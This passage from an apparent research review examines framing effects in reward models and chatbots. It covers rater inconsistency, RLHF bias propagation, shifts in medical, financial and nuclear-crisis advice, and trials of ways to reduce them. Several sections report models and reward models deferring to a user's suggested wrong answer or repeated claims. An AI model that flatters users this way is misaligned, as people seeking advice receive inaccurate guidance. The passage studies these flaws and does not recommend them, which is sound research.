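Some of the evidence is consistent with this. If the flat line for negative words came only from the wording of the prompt, "worst" should have reversed the pattern as reliably as "best" produced it, but it did so in only half of the models. The researchers also compared the models' rankings of thousands of things and concepts with rankings from a website where visitors vote on which of two they rank higher. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.19 for the 100 things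 that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. However, the visitors are not a representative sample, and they too had answered a positively worded question.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives no reason to expect the effect. With two responses, "A is better" and "B is worse" are the same label, so a consistent rater would produce the same training data whether asked to pick the better response or the worse one. The suggestion therefore depends on raters choosing differently when the question changes, as people did with the holidays.

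People's ratings of prompts and AI outputs can be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyses one dataset in which raters scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical wording. Wording may not explain all of this variation. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

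Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, came closer to a test by changing only the question put to raters. Three groups of nine people compared 50 pairs of routes for a vehicle on a grid. One group said which route they preferred, another which had better immediate outcomes, and the third which reflected better decision-making. Choices shifted slightly towards the criterion in the question, although only the shift for immediate outcomes was statistically significant. The rewards learned from those choices also changed. But the questions named different criteria, so this is not evidence that "better" and "worse" would produce different choices.

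Developers have also asked people to pick the worse response before. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers picked the more helpful response in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behavior. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes training a model on such choices to give more harmful responses lower scores. The first paper suggests that collecting data this way made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, because each chosen response continued the conversation and the data therefore contained many conversations that grew steadily worse. It does not compare the two questions on the same responses.

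A researcher could settle the matter by having half of the raters pick the better response in each pair and the other half pick the worse, then training one reward model on each set of labels. The test should use realistic harmful responses, because the sentiment of single words is a poor measure of harm. For example, "despair" is a negative word that harms nobody, while clear instructions for making a poison may contain no negative words.

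### Larger biases in reward models

Reward models have other biases whose effects on their choices are easier to measure. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time and gave both versions to four reward models and three LLM judges. The models chose the version formatted as a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. People like lists too, so the preference for lists is less of an error than it looks. The reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than 50% of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

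These are features of the response, so they don't cancel. The same is true of the phrases, such as "I am a woman", that Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They describe the phrases as additions to the query but put them at the start of the responses. A reward model trained on legal advice preferred a response with "I am a woman" to the same response without it almost 99% of the time.

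Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models and found that the direction of a bias can change from one model to another. An older model, DeBERTa, favored long answers to school maths problems, while several newer ones penalised correct answers for being long, probably because their developers had tried to remove the earlier bias. Starting a correct answer with an expression of doubt reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

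Their test of agreement with the user is the most relevant to prompt wording, because the user's suggestion is part of the prompt. They used only questions that the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Favors the wrong answer when the user suggests it | Fails to favor the right answer when the user suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 4.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 10.7% |
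| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 16.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 0.4% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 39.8% |

The last column roughly shows how often any change to the prompt changes the ranking. DeBERTa often stops favoring the right answer even when the user suggests it. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never does, yet it favors a wrong answer in 58.3% of cases when the user suggests one, so the suggestion itself probably changes its ranking. A prompt can therefore change which response a reward model scores higher, as a framing effect would have to do to remain after the cancellation. But a suggested answer adds a claim, so this is emphasis framing, and the size of the effect is weak evidence of what equivalent gain and loss wordings would do.

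### From the reward model to the trained chatbot

Nobody appears to have traced a framing effect from a reward model into a chatbot trained on its scores. Fein and colleagues did not examine whether the biases they measured carry over, and Christian and colleagues say it is unclear how RLHF affects the ones they measured. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) derives how a consistent shift in raters' choices would pass through both stages of training. The effect it predicts is larger when the penalty λ is smaller, but the paper notes that its size in real systems is unknown.

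The closest experiment is in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026). They used questions covering 29 of the 30 biases in Malberg and colleagues' test set, and kept only the least biased and most biased answers to each. They then simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train Mistral-7B. The share of less biased answers fell from 42.4% to about 1.8%.

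Training thus turned a 75% majority in the labels into near-unanimity in the chatbot's answers. The formulas above suggest that this happened because the penalty was weak (λ = 0.04). Odds of three to one correspond to a lead of only ln 3, or about 1.1 points, but dividing that lead by 0.04 makes it decisive. The experiment shows that biased labels can produce a biased chatbot, but not whether a reward model's sensitivity to framing does the same, because the labels rewarded the biased answers directly and the researchers did not compare matched wordings of the same prompt.

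A direct experiment would start with decisions described in equivalent gain and loss wordings, each with two fixed responses, one recommending the safe option and one the gamble. The framing effect in the reward model would be

(r(gain, safe) − r(gain, gamble)) − (r(loss, safe) − r(loss, gamble))

which is zero if the wording only adds a constant. The researcher would then train several copies of one chatbot on the original scores and several on corrected scores, in which each response receives the average of its scores under the two wordings. If the reward model passes on its framing effect, the framing gap on new scenarios should grow more in the first group than in the second. A third group could train on the corrected scores with a fixed amount subtracted under loss wording. If the cancellation holds in practice, its framing gap should match that of the second group.

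## Advice on medicine, money, law and war

People who ask a chatbot for advice word the question themselves. A patient may mention a treatment's chance of working or its chance of failing, depending on how a doctor or leaflet described it. Researchers have tested whether such differences in wording change the advice, first with medical cases and more recently with investments, legal disputes and nuclear crises.

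### One probability, two wordings

Zhang and colleagues, whose GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro results appear in the discussion of reasoning models, used equivalent frames. GPT-5 drafted 288 situations in which someone is considering a serious step, and the researchers kept and edited 240 of them, 60 each in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. Each situation appeared with four different chances of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and in three wordings, for a total of 2,880 prompts. The gain wording gives the chance of the good outcome, and the loss wording gives the chance that it won't happen. The third wording was meant to be neutral, but like the gain wording, it states the chance of success, so the researchers gave it less weight.

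In one finance scenario, a user with $20,000 in savings is thinking of investing $8,000 in a friend's startup. The gain wording mentions a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss wording a 40% chance that it will not. Each statement implies the other, but neither settles whether the investment is wise. If failure would cost the whole $8,000, the investment breaks even on average when the profit from success, G, satisfies

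0.6 × G = 0.4 × $8,000

which gives G ≈ $5,333. The model has to guess whether the startup could earn that much, and how badly the user would miss 40% of their savings. It could reasonably answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", but it has no obvious reason to answer one wording differently from the other.

Seven models answered every prompt at temperature zero. Each reply contained a recommendation of "yes", "no" or "uncertain", a short explanation, and scores from 1 to 5 for the risk of the action, the strength of the guidance and the model's confidence. In 6,644 cases, a model gave valid answers to all three wordings of a situation. In 2,153 of these cases (32.4%), the model's recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings.

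| Gain wording | Loss wording | Cases | Share of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 | 60% |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 | 32% |
| No, or uncertain | Uncertain, or yes | 129 | 6% |
| Yes or no | The opposite | 42 | 2% |

Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" therefore occurred in only 0.63% of all cases. In at least 92% of the changes, the advice was more cautious under loss wording. This is attribute framing, because the wording describes only the step the user is considering, and the models shifted in the same direction as people usually do. In the disease problem, by contrast, loss wording describes both options and leads people to gamble.

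| Model | Recommendation changed | Reversed between "yes" and "no" | Rise in risk score under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

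Without GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the seven models, the average falls to about 27%. How much a model's risk scores rise doesn't reliably show how often its recommendation changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini changed their advice about equally often, although GPT-4.1-mini's risk scores rose three times as much.

The wording mattered most when success was unlikely. Loss wording raised the risk score by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, by 0.29 at 40%, by 0.21 at 60% and by 0.11 at 80%. It also raised the models' confidence ratings by 0.79 points at a 20% chance of success, but lowered them by 0.14 points at 80%.

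The models may be responding to the size of the number they read. When success is unlikely, the loss wording contains the larger number, and "an 80% chance of failure" seems to justify a firm "no" better than "a 20% chance of success" does. When success is likely, the gain wording contains the larger number. But this can't be the whole explanation, because at a 60% chance of success the loss wording contains the smaller number (40%), and the models were still slightly more confident under it.

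### How much of the change a reader would notice

Three people with backgrounds in computer science rated 140 pairs of replies without knowing which model or wording had produced them. They judged that replies to the loss wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale) and guided the user more directly (3.55 against 3.23). They saw no clear difference in how certain the replies sounded. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, but their risk ratings matched the models' own risk scores fairly well (correlation 0.70).

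These differences are about a quarter to a third of a point. They are averages that include many pairs in which the recommendation stayed the same, so they don't show how different a changed reply would look to a user. But they suggest that counting changed labels makes the effect seem larger than it would to someone reading the explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how often the advice changed when the wording did not. They rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each question three times. Answers to the same wording disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, compared with 34.3% for answers to opposite wordings. Run-to-run variation therefore explains only a small part of the effect in these models.

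At a temperature of zero, however, repeated answers agree more than they would in an ordinary chat, and small shifts in a model's leaning can look like complete changes of recommendation. Individual models' rates also differed between tests. In the conversational test, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice in 14.1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0%, the reverse of their order in the main test. With only 32 scenarios, the reversal may be partly luck, but it is a reason not to rank models by the main table.

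Some of the extra caution could be sensible, since the user's wording may reveal doubts. But wording is weak evidence of doubt, because people often repeat a figure in the form they first heard.

### Medical advice

Doctors are susceptible to this kind of wording too. In one experiment, 424 physicians, along with patients and graduate students, imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read the chances of living and others the chances of dying. *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on a similar case, along with cases for nine other biases. GPT-4 recommended surgery 75% of the time when the case gave survival figures and 12% when it gave mortality figures.

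That gap of 63 percentage points is larger than the 34-point gap found among physicians in earlier research, according to *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025), a news article about the study. Gemini showed no framing effect on the same case. Petrova also reports that the researchers got the model's percentages by telling it to play 500 clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location. These details made little difference to the answers, so the 75% is closer to a count of repeated runs of one model than to a survey of 500 doctors. The case also resembles a famous published problem, so GPT-4 may have partly reproduced the known result.

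GPT-4 avoided one of the ten biases. When it interpreted a positive screening test, it correctly allowed for false positives 94% of the time in one version of the question and 93% in the other. That question has a computable answer, unlike the choice of a cancer treatment, so the result fits the hypothesis that wording matters less when an answer can be computed.

Both of those models are long out of date. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each prompt contained summaries of clinical trials that Cochrane, which reviews medical research, had used in one of its reviews, followed by a positive question ("Does X work for Y?") or a negative one ("Does X not work for Y?"). Gemini 2.5 Flash then read each reply and recorded whether it described the outcome as higher, lower, the same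 or uncertain with the treatment.

A model's two replies reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time when it answered the positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when it answered the positive and the negative question. Changing the wording therefore added about 4 percentage points to a disagreement rate that was already 24%. Replacing medical terms with plain language did not change the size of the effect.

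Framing may not explain all of this modest difference. The researchers never compared two answers to the same negative question. If negative questions produce more variable answers, agreement would fall even if the wording didn't push the answers in a particular direction. Many of the pairs also differ in more than wording. In some, the user reports that a friend or a doctor said the treatment does or doesn't work, which is emphasis framing.

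The same problem affects the larger gap that Yun and colleagues found in four-turn conversations, where agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%. By the second turn, the user has mentioned a friend's good or bad experience and many similar online testimonials. By the third, the user has concluded that the treatment is the right choice or a dangerous one, and asks the model to confirm it. The growing gap in most models is therefore stronger evidence that they give way to a user's repeated claims than that gain or loss wording affects them.

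The effect in this study is much smaller than the roughly 27-point difference between Zhang and colleagues' two disagreement rates. The trial summaries may explain part of the contrast, because the models could check the question against them. The studies also measured different things. Yun and colleagues recorded what a reply said about the evidence, while Zhang and colleagues recorded what it told the user to do. A model could describe the trial results the same way in both replies but recommend the treatment in only one.

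### Real patients' cases in the patient's voice

*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compares language models' advice on brain aneurysms with specialists' decisions. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that may burst. Doctors can monitor it, fill it with metal coils through a thin tube, or open the skull and clip it. Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) took 67 cases from a neurovascular service in Melbourne, whose specialists had recommended monitoring for 49 patients and treatment for 18. They gave each case to Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro in four versions, five times each, and used the majority answer.

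The first version was a clinician's description, and the second gave the same facts in the patient's voice. The other two each added a sentence to the second version expressing the patient's anxiety, either about having treatment or about leaving the aneurysm untreated.

Some of the advice changed when the narrator was the patient instead of a clinician. Recommendations for clipping fell from 17 cases to 5 for Gemini, from 17 to 8 for ChatGPT and from 9 to 5 for Claude. Gemini stopped recommending treatment in seven cases and did not start recommending it in any. No model left a case undecided when a clinician described it, but Gemini and Claude each left four undecided when the patient did.

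Claude responded most to anxiety about treatment. In ten cases it went from recommending treatment to not committing, and it never went the other way or switched from treatment to monitoring. Its advice became noncommittal instead of reversing, as most of the changed advice did in Zhang and colleagues' test.

These versions are not equivalent frames, because a patient's fear of surgery is a legitimate reason to reconsider it, and a model may be right to speak more cautiously to a patient than to a clinician. The comparison with specialists shows whether the changes brought the advice closer to expert opinion. Changing the narrator moved the advice to the specialists' choice in 20 cases and to a different choice in 18. Adding anxiety moved it to the specialists' choice in 10 cases and to a different choice in 18. The second result looks harmful, but a split of 18 to 10 could easily be due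 to chance.

In simulated consultations, *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* found that patients' biased accounts drew models towards the wrong diagnoses those patients favored. A model that does this is accepting a false claim, which is a more serious failure than sensitivity to wording.

### Choosing between patients

Governments and hospitals also decide who receives care when there isn't enough for everyone. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) asked models to choose between two patients, then gave them new information about wealth, race or caregiving in either neutral or morally charged language. GPT-5-mini changed its choice nearly every time the language was charged. GPT-5.2 changed its choice about twice as often with charged language as with neutral language when the information concerned wealth, but hardly more often when it concerned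 caregiving. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 were more sensitive to charged language about race and caregiving. In all four models, charged information about race shifted the choice towards the second patient more than neutral information did.

Moral language adds a judgment to the fact it states, so this too is emphasis framing. It is still a concern for any institution that might use a model to set priorities, because whoever writes the case notes could influence who gets treated. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of equivalent frames for budgets, taxes or welfare, so the disease problem remains the closest substitute.

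### Military crises and civilian decisions

Payne tested seven scenarios. Three were civilian (including the coach with two minutes left to play), three were international disputes, and one was a French translation of one of those disputes. In every scenario, the model chose between a guaranteed half point, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two points. Payne ran each version 25 times on each of five models, counting Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking as two. The table combines the results from all five.

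| Scenario | Chose the safe option, gain version | Chose the safe option, loss version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% | +80.8 |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% | +42.3 |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% | +30.4 |
| Border dispute in French | 40.0% | 24.8% | +15.2 |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% | −3.2 |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% | −5.9 |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% | −45.6 |

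In four scenarios, the models followed the classic pattern of taking more risk when the options were framed as losses. Two scenarios showed almost no difference overall, and the career scenario showed a large difference in the opposite direction, which appeared in all five models. Payne concludes that the language of each setting affects the models' attitude to risk, so that talk of sport encourages gambling and talk of business encourages caution.

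A simpler explanation is that the career scenario has the same flaw as the championship game, because its two versions also describe different situations. In the loss version, the worker's industry is shrinking and laying people off, which is a good reason to take a guaranteed job. In the gain version, the worker can move into a growing field and can more safely look around. Sensible advice would therefore favor safety for a worker in a shrinking industry and risk for a coach who is far behind, which is what the models recommended.

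The territorial disputes have the same problem. In the loss version of the maritime crisis, another state's navy controls waters that belong to the model's country. In the gain version, the other state's behavior gives the country an excuse to extend its control. The models sent warships more often in the loss version, and many people would consider defending territory more justifiable than using a crisis to gain more. None of these gaps can be read as a framing gap in the strict sense, because the two versions of each scenario describe different facts.

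The purely mathematical version, in which the difference disappeared, can't settle which explanation is right, because Payne removed the situation along with the wording.

The French translation is closer to a test of wording alone, because it describes the same border dispute as the English version. The models chose the most aggressive option in 12 of 245 valid answers in French and in none of 240 in English. This difference is unlikely to be chance if the answers are independent, but it comes from one scenario and one translation. Across the three English disputes, losing ground made the models more willing to match an opponent's force, but they chose the most aggressive option, an all-out operation, only once in 720 answers.

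Calculating the average payoffs did not stop o3 from taking more risk in the military crises or prevent a large difference in the career scenario. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 read the explanations and found this calculation in about 80% of the answers to the career scenario, compared with 20% to 35% in the disputes.

### Nuclear crises

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight more recent models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The scenarios cover escalation in a crisis, arms control, and whether states should acquire nuclear weapons or stop others from doing so. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and added different sentences to the scenarios, producing 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times between July and October 2026, giving about 380,000 responses.

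The researchers could measure the effect of the added sentences only in the 76 escalation scenarios, because the other scenarios always included them. In one escalation scenario, China has used conventional weapons to destroy half of the United States' nuclear arsenal. The plain version then asks how the United States should proceed. Another version adds that strategists see a possible threat to the nation's existence and that some people advocate a high-yield nuclear strike. The model chooses between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The table shows how often each model chose either nuclear option.

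| Model | No added sentences | With existential threat and strategic strike | Change (points) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.8% | 24.0% | +8.3 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.8% | 17.0% | +4.2 | Yes |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.9% | 25.0% | +4.1 | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.4% | 16.6% | +2.2 | No |
| ERNIE 4.5-300B | 7.9% | 9.6% | +1.7 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 10.7% | +1.1 | No |
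| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2% | 13.2% | 0.0 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.3% | 9.8% | −0.5 | No |

A third version, which mentioned a smaller tactical strike instead, had a significant effect only on DeepSeek. Nearly all the nuclear choices were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its escalation answers.

This is emphasis framing, and the added sentences contain information an adviser should consider. If analysts believe a country's survival is at stake, a stronger response may be justified. The remark that some people favor a nuclear strike is weaker evidence, since it reports an opinion without a reason. The two sentences always appeared together, so the experiment can't distinguish a reasonable response to the threat from a tendency to follow a suggestion.

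The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation could come from the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled each time. The average effects in the table can still be reliable, since each percentage is based on nearly 10,000 answers. But 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers, so for someone who asks it once, chance may matter more than the added sentences.

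Changing the country had a larger effect than adding the sentences. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% of the time for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies, and the models sometimes referred to these policies. For example, a quarter of the sampled explanations for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

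### From simulated advice to real decisions

None of these experiments recorded what anyone did after reading the advice. A change from "uncertain" to "no" might stop an investor from backing a friend's startup, or make no difference because the investor had already decided. The experiments also ended before the user could reply, except for Yun and colleagues' scripted conversations. In a real exchange, a model could ask how much the startup might earn, and the answer could matter far more than how the user first described the odds.

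Requiring a model to choose from fixed answers can make it look more decisive than it is. Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the options on a sample of prompts, and the models did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 arms control rejections proposed cooperating under certain conditions, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing did not allow.

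Real questions are also messier than the ones researchers write. Yun and colleagues cite a 2026 randomized study by Bean and colleagues in which models performed worse as medical assistants when members of the public used them, probably because people's questions were vague or incomplete. An omitted symptom could change the advice more than any choice between survival and mortality figures. But real users may also combine a negative description with fear, rumours and leading questions, which together could have a larger effect than the wording alone.

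Zhang and colleagues point out that consistent advice is not necessarily good advice. A model that answered "uncertain" to everything would get a perfect score on their test and be useless. Most of their scenarios have no correct answer, and neither do the nuclear scenarios, so these studies can show that advice changed but not which version was better. Narayan and colleagues compared the models with specialists, but the specialists had not seen the cases in different wordings, so the study doesn't show whether specialists would have been more consistent than the models.

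That comparison matters because the alternative to a chatbot is usually a person. If doctors change their recommendations with the wording as much as a model does, replacing a doctor with a model leaves the patient no worse off in this respect. The risk is greater when patients use a chatbot to check a decision they have already half made. A patient who has heard only about the chance of failure is likely to be wary of a treatment, and a model given the same figure in the same form may give a more cautious answer too. The patient would then take the model's agreement as a second opinion, even though the same wording had influenced both.

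In government, a model is more likely to draft assessments and options than to make the final decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Officials might notice and discard a rash suggestion, or they might come to see nuclear threats as routine because the model suggests them so often. Jensen and colleagues raise the second possibility, but their experiment had no human participants, so it can't show which is more likely.

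## Trials of ways to reduce the effects

Researchers have tried to reduce framing and anchoring effects by rewriting the input, changing the question, altering how the model reaches its answer, and removing irrelevant details from the prompt. Most of the trials used a few dozen questions or small open models.

### Restating the probability

Zhang and colleagues tested a step that rewrites the user's probability before the model sees it. If a user writes that an investment has a 40% chance of not leading to a positive outcome, the step replaces the sentence with one that gives both figures in a fixed order, a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome. The model receives the same sentence if the user mentions only the 60% chance of success.

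They compared this with leaving the user's wording unchanged and instructing the model to work out both probabilities itself, then base its advice on them and the facts, whether the wording was positive or negative. They tried both methods on the 32 conversational scenarios and three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) that they had used to measure run-to-run variation.

| Prompt | Recommendation changed between gain and loss wording | Rise in risk score under loss wording |
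|---|---|---|
| Conversational question | 34.20% | 0.363 |
| Same question with the instruction | 22.83% | 0.154 |
| Probability restated | 6.68% | −0.010 |

The instruction removed about a third of the changes, and the restatement removed about four fifths. The 6.68% that remained after the restatement is close to the run-to-run variation of 7.12%, as one would expect, because the restatement makes the gain and loss prompts identical. It removes the difference in wording without making the models less sensitive to wording.

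That makes the step dependable when it can be applied, but the trial did not test whether software can find and replace the probability in a real user's message. The researchers wrote the prompts with a slot for the probability sentence, so they could replace it exactly. A user may write that "most people recover" or describe three possible outcomes, and software that misread the message would give the model a false figure.

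The standard sentence always puts the good outcome first, which is also a frame. This could make all the advice a little more favorable without affecting its consistency, which is what the trial measured. Repeating the test with the bad outcome first would show whether the order matters. It might, because people still show a framing effect when both options in the disease problem are fully described.

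The test set was small, with eight scenarios from each of four domains. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 56.5% of the conversational comparisons and accounted for more than half of all the changes. The average is therefore weaker evidence about newer models, which showed a smaller effect to begin with.

### Asking the question both ways

A judge that leans towards "yes" will call too many texts toxic when the question is "Is this toxic?" and too few when it is "Is this non-toxic?" Asking both questions and averaging the verdicts cancels the lean. Let q be the probability that the judge would call a text toxic if it had no lean, and let c be the amount the lean adds to the probability of "yes". Then

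P("yes" to "Is this toxic?") = q + c

P("yes" to "Is this non-toxic?") = (1 − q) + c

Answering "no" to the second question means calling the text toxic, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − q + c) = q − c. The average of the two verdicts is

½ × [(q + c) + (q − c)] = q

and half the difference between them is c, so the same two questions also measure the lean. If the judge leans towards "no", c is negative and cancels in the same way. This matters because the direction varies between judges, as the experiment with negated questions showed.

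Averaging the two verdicts does not cancel an error about a particular text. If the judge misreads a text and this raises q by 0.3, both verdicts and their average rise by 0.3. If it misreads only the negative question about that text, half of the error remains in the average. In this invented example, the judge leans towards "yes" by 15 percentage points and calls a text toxic when the probability is above 50%.

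| Text | Correct verdict | "Toxic" when asked "Is this toxic?" | "Toxic" when asked "Is this non-toxic?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct insult | Toxic | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Blunt criticism | Non-toxic | 55% | 25% | 40% |
| News report quoting a slur | Non-toxic | 85% | 55% | 70% |

Averaging corrects the verdict on the blunt criticism, which was wrong only because of the judge's lean. It does not help with the news report, because the judge misclassifies the quotation as abuse whichever question it is given.

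A lean can't add a full 15 points when the probability is already 95%, so the simple formula fails near the ends of the scale. Haonan Huang uses a model that avoids this problem:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of the same verdict under the two questions, θ is the model's underlying position, m is the pull of the wording, s is how gradually the answers change, and σ is an S-shaped curve with σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). It follows that

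p₊ + p₋ − 1 = σ((θ + m)/s) − σ((m − θ)/s)

which is positive exactly when θ is positive. The average therefore falls on the correct side of 50% even though it no longer equals the probability without the lean. This still requires the pull to be equally strong under both questions.

The method doubles the number of calls, so the 300 jailbreak items in the negation experiment would take 600. One answer to each question gives no probabilities to average, so the engineer would accept GPT-5's 268 consistent pairs of verdicts and send the 32 contradictory pairs to a person. Running each question five times would allow averaging but take 3,000 calls. Two questions also cancel a bias toward the option printed first, provided that "yes" comes first in both. Separating that bias from a bias toward the word "yes" takes four questions.

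Calibration takes less computation. The engineer measures the model's bias toward certain answers once, for example by giving it an input with no content and seeing which answer it favors, and then subtracts that bias from later answers. The engineer has to repeat the measurement for each task and answer format, because the bias can change with either.

Another option is to ask for numerical ratings instead of yes-no answers. In Huang's moral dilemmas, positions based on ratings typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent forms, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the biases in yes-no answers reached 0.9. But moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the result doesn't show that ratings would make a grader more accurate.

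### Making the model reconsider

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, had the model consider the opposite wording before settling on an answer. The procedure takes four calls:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. It rewrites the question with the opposite framing, for example by changing "Who was acting calmly?" to "Who was acting irrationally?"
3. It writes a guideline for answering both versions consistently and without stereotypes.
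4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and revises it if necessary.

The DeFrame study tested eight Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The largest improvement was on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one item, a man and a woman stay behind after a party, and the model must say which of them acted irrationally, or answer that it can't tell. DeFrame reduced the average bias score by 93% and the difference in bias between positive and negative questions by 92%.

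These figures probably overstate what the method can do. Lim and colleagues used only the BBQ items with too little information to answer, for which "unknown" is always correct, and the guideline prompt names "unknown" as the safe answer when evidence is lacking. A model that answered "unknown" to everything would get a perfect score. BBQ also has items that identify the right person, and testing those would show whether the extra caution reduces accuracy.

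A set of yes-no decisions is closer to the work of a judge. Each question has a positive and a negative version, such as whether an insurer should approve a claim or whether it should reject it. The effect of wording on how the models treated women relative to men shrank for five of the eight models and grew for three. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.036 to 0.126, measured as a difference in log-odds. Some of the pairs may be faulty because the facts differ as well as the wording. In one printed example, the applicant for a security clearance has good character references in the positive version and poor ones in the negative version.

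Much of the benefit on BBQ came from having the model revise its answers. When Llama 3.1 8B did so without seeing the opposite wording, the gap between positive and negative questions about disability fell from 12.3 points to 2.1. The full procedure reduced it to 0.2. For questions about gender, revision alone widened the gap from 3.9 points to 5.1, but the full procedure narrowed it to 2.5.

### Changing the model's internal activations

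Researchers with access to a model's internals can also change its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In CogBias, Huang and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. They averaged the difference in activations to get a direction v, then subtracted a multiple of it while the model answered new questions:

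h′ = h − αv

where h is the original activation and α is the strength of the change. With the best settings, the bias score (the share of answers that they classified as biased) fell by 26% to 32%.

The paper's control experiment undermines the idea that the chosen direction, v, represents bias, because pushing the activations in a random direction reduced bias about as well. For judgment biases, which include anchoring, the chosen direction lowered Llama's bias score by 0.121 and random directions lowered it by 0.111. For Qwen, the reductions were 0.120 and 0.123. None of the eight comparisons between chosen and random directions showed a statistically significant difference.

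More likely, any large enough disturbance disrupts many of the model's behaviors, including the one the test looks for. In preliminary runs with a strength of only 0.5, accuracy on elementary questions such as the capital of France fell from 100% to 6.7%. Huang and colleagues report that Llama lost less than one percentage point on average across 25 benchmarks, but they measured this at a strength of 0.1, where its bias score fell by only 0.05 to 0.09. The best reductions in bias used strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. For judgment biases, Qwen needed a strength of 2.2 even under the looser standard for preserving its abilities, and it lost an average of 19 points across the benchmarks and about 50 points on a test of medical knowledge.

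Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, combined a change to the activations with an instruction. (This is a different group from the one that tested negated questions.) Their method, VALIGN, has three stages:

1. The researchers ask the model which values guide its decisions and record the activation as a direction w.
2. They compare activations for framed and unframed versions of many scenarios, and find the four directions in which the framing changes them most.
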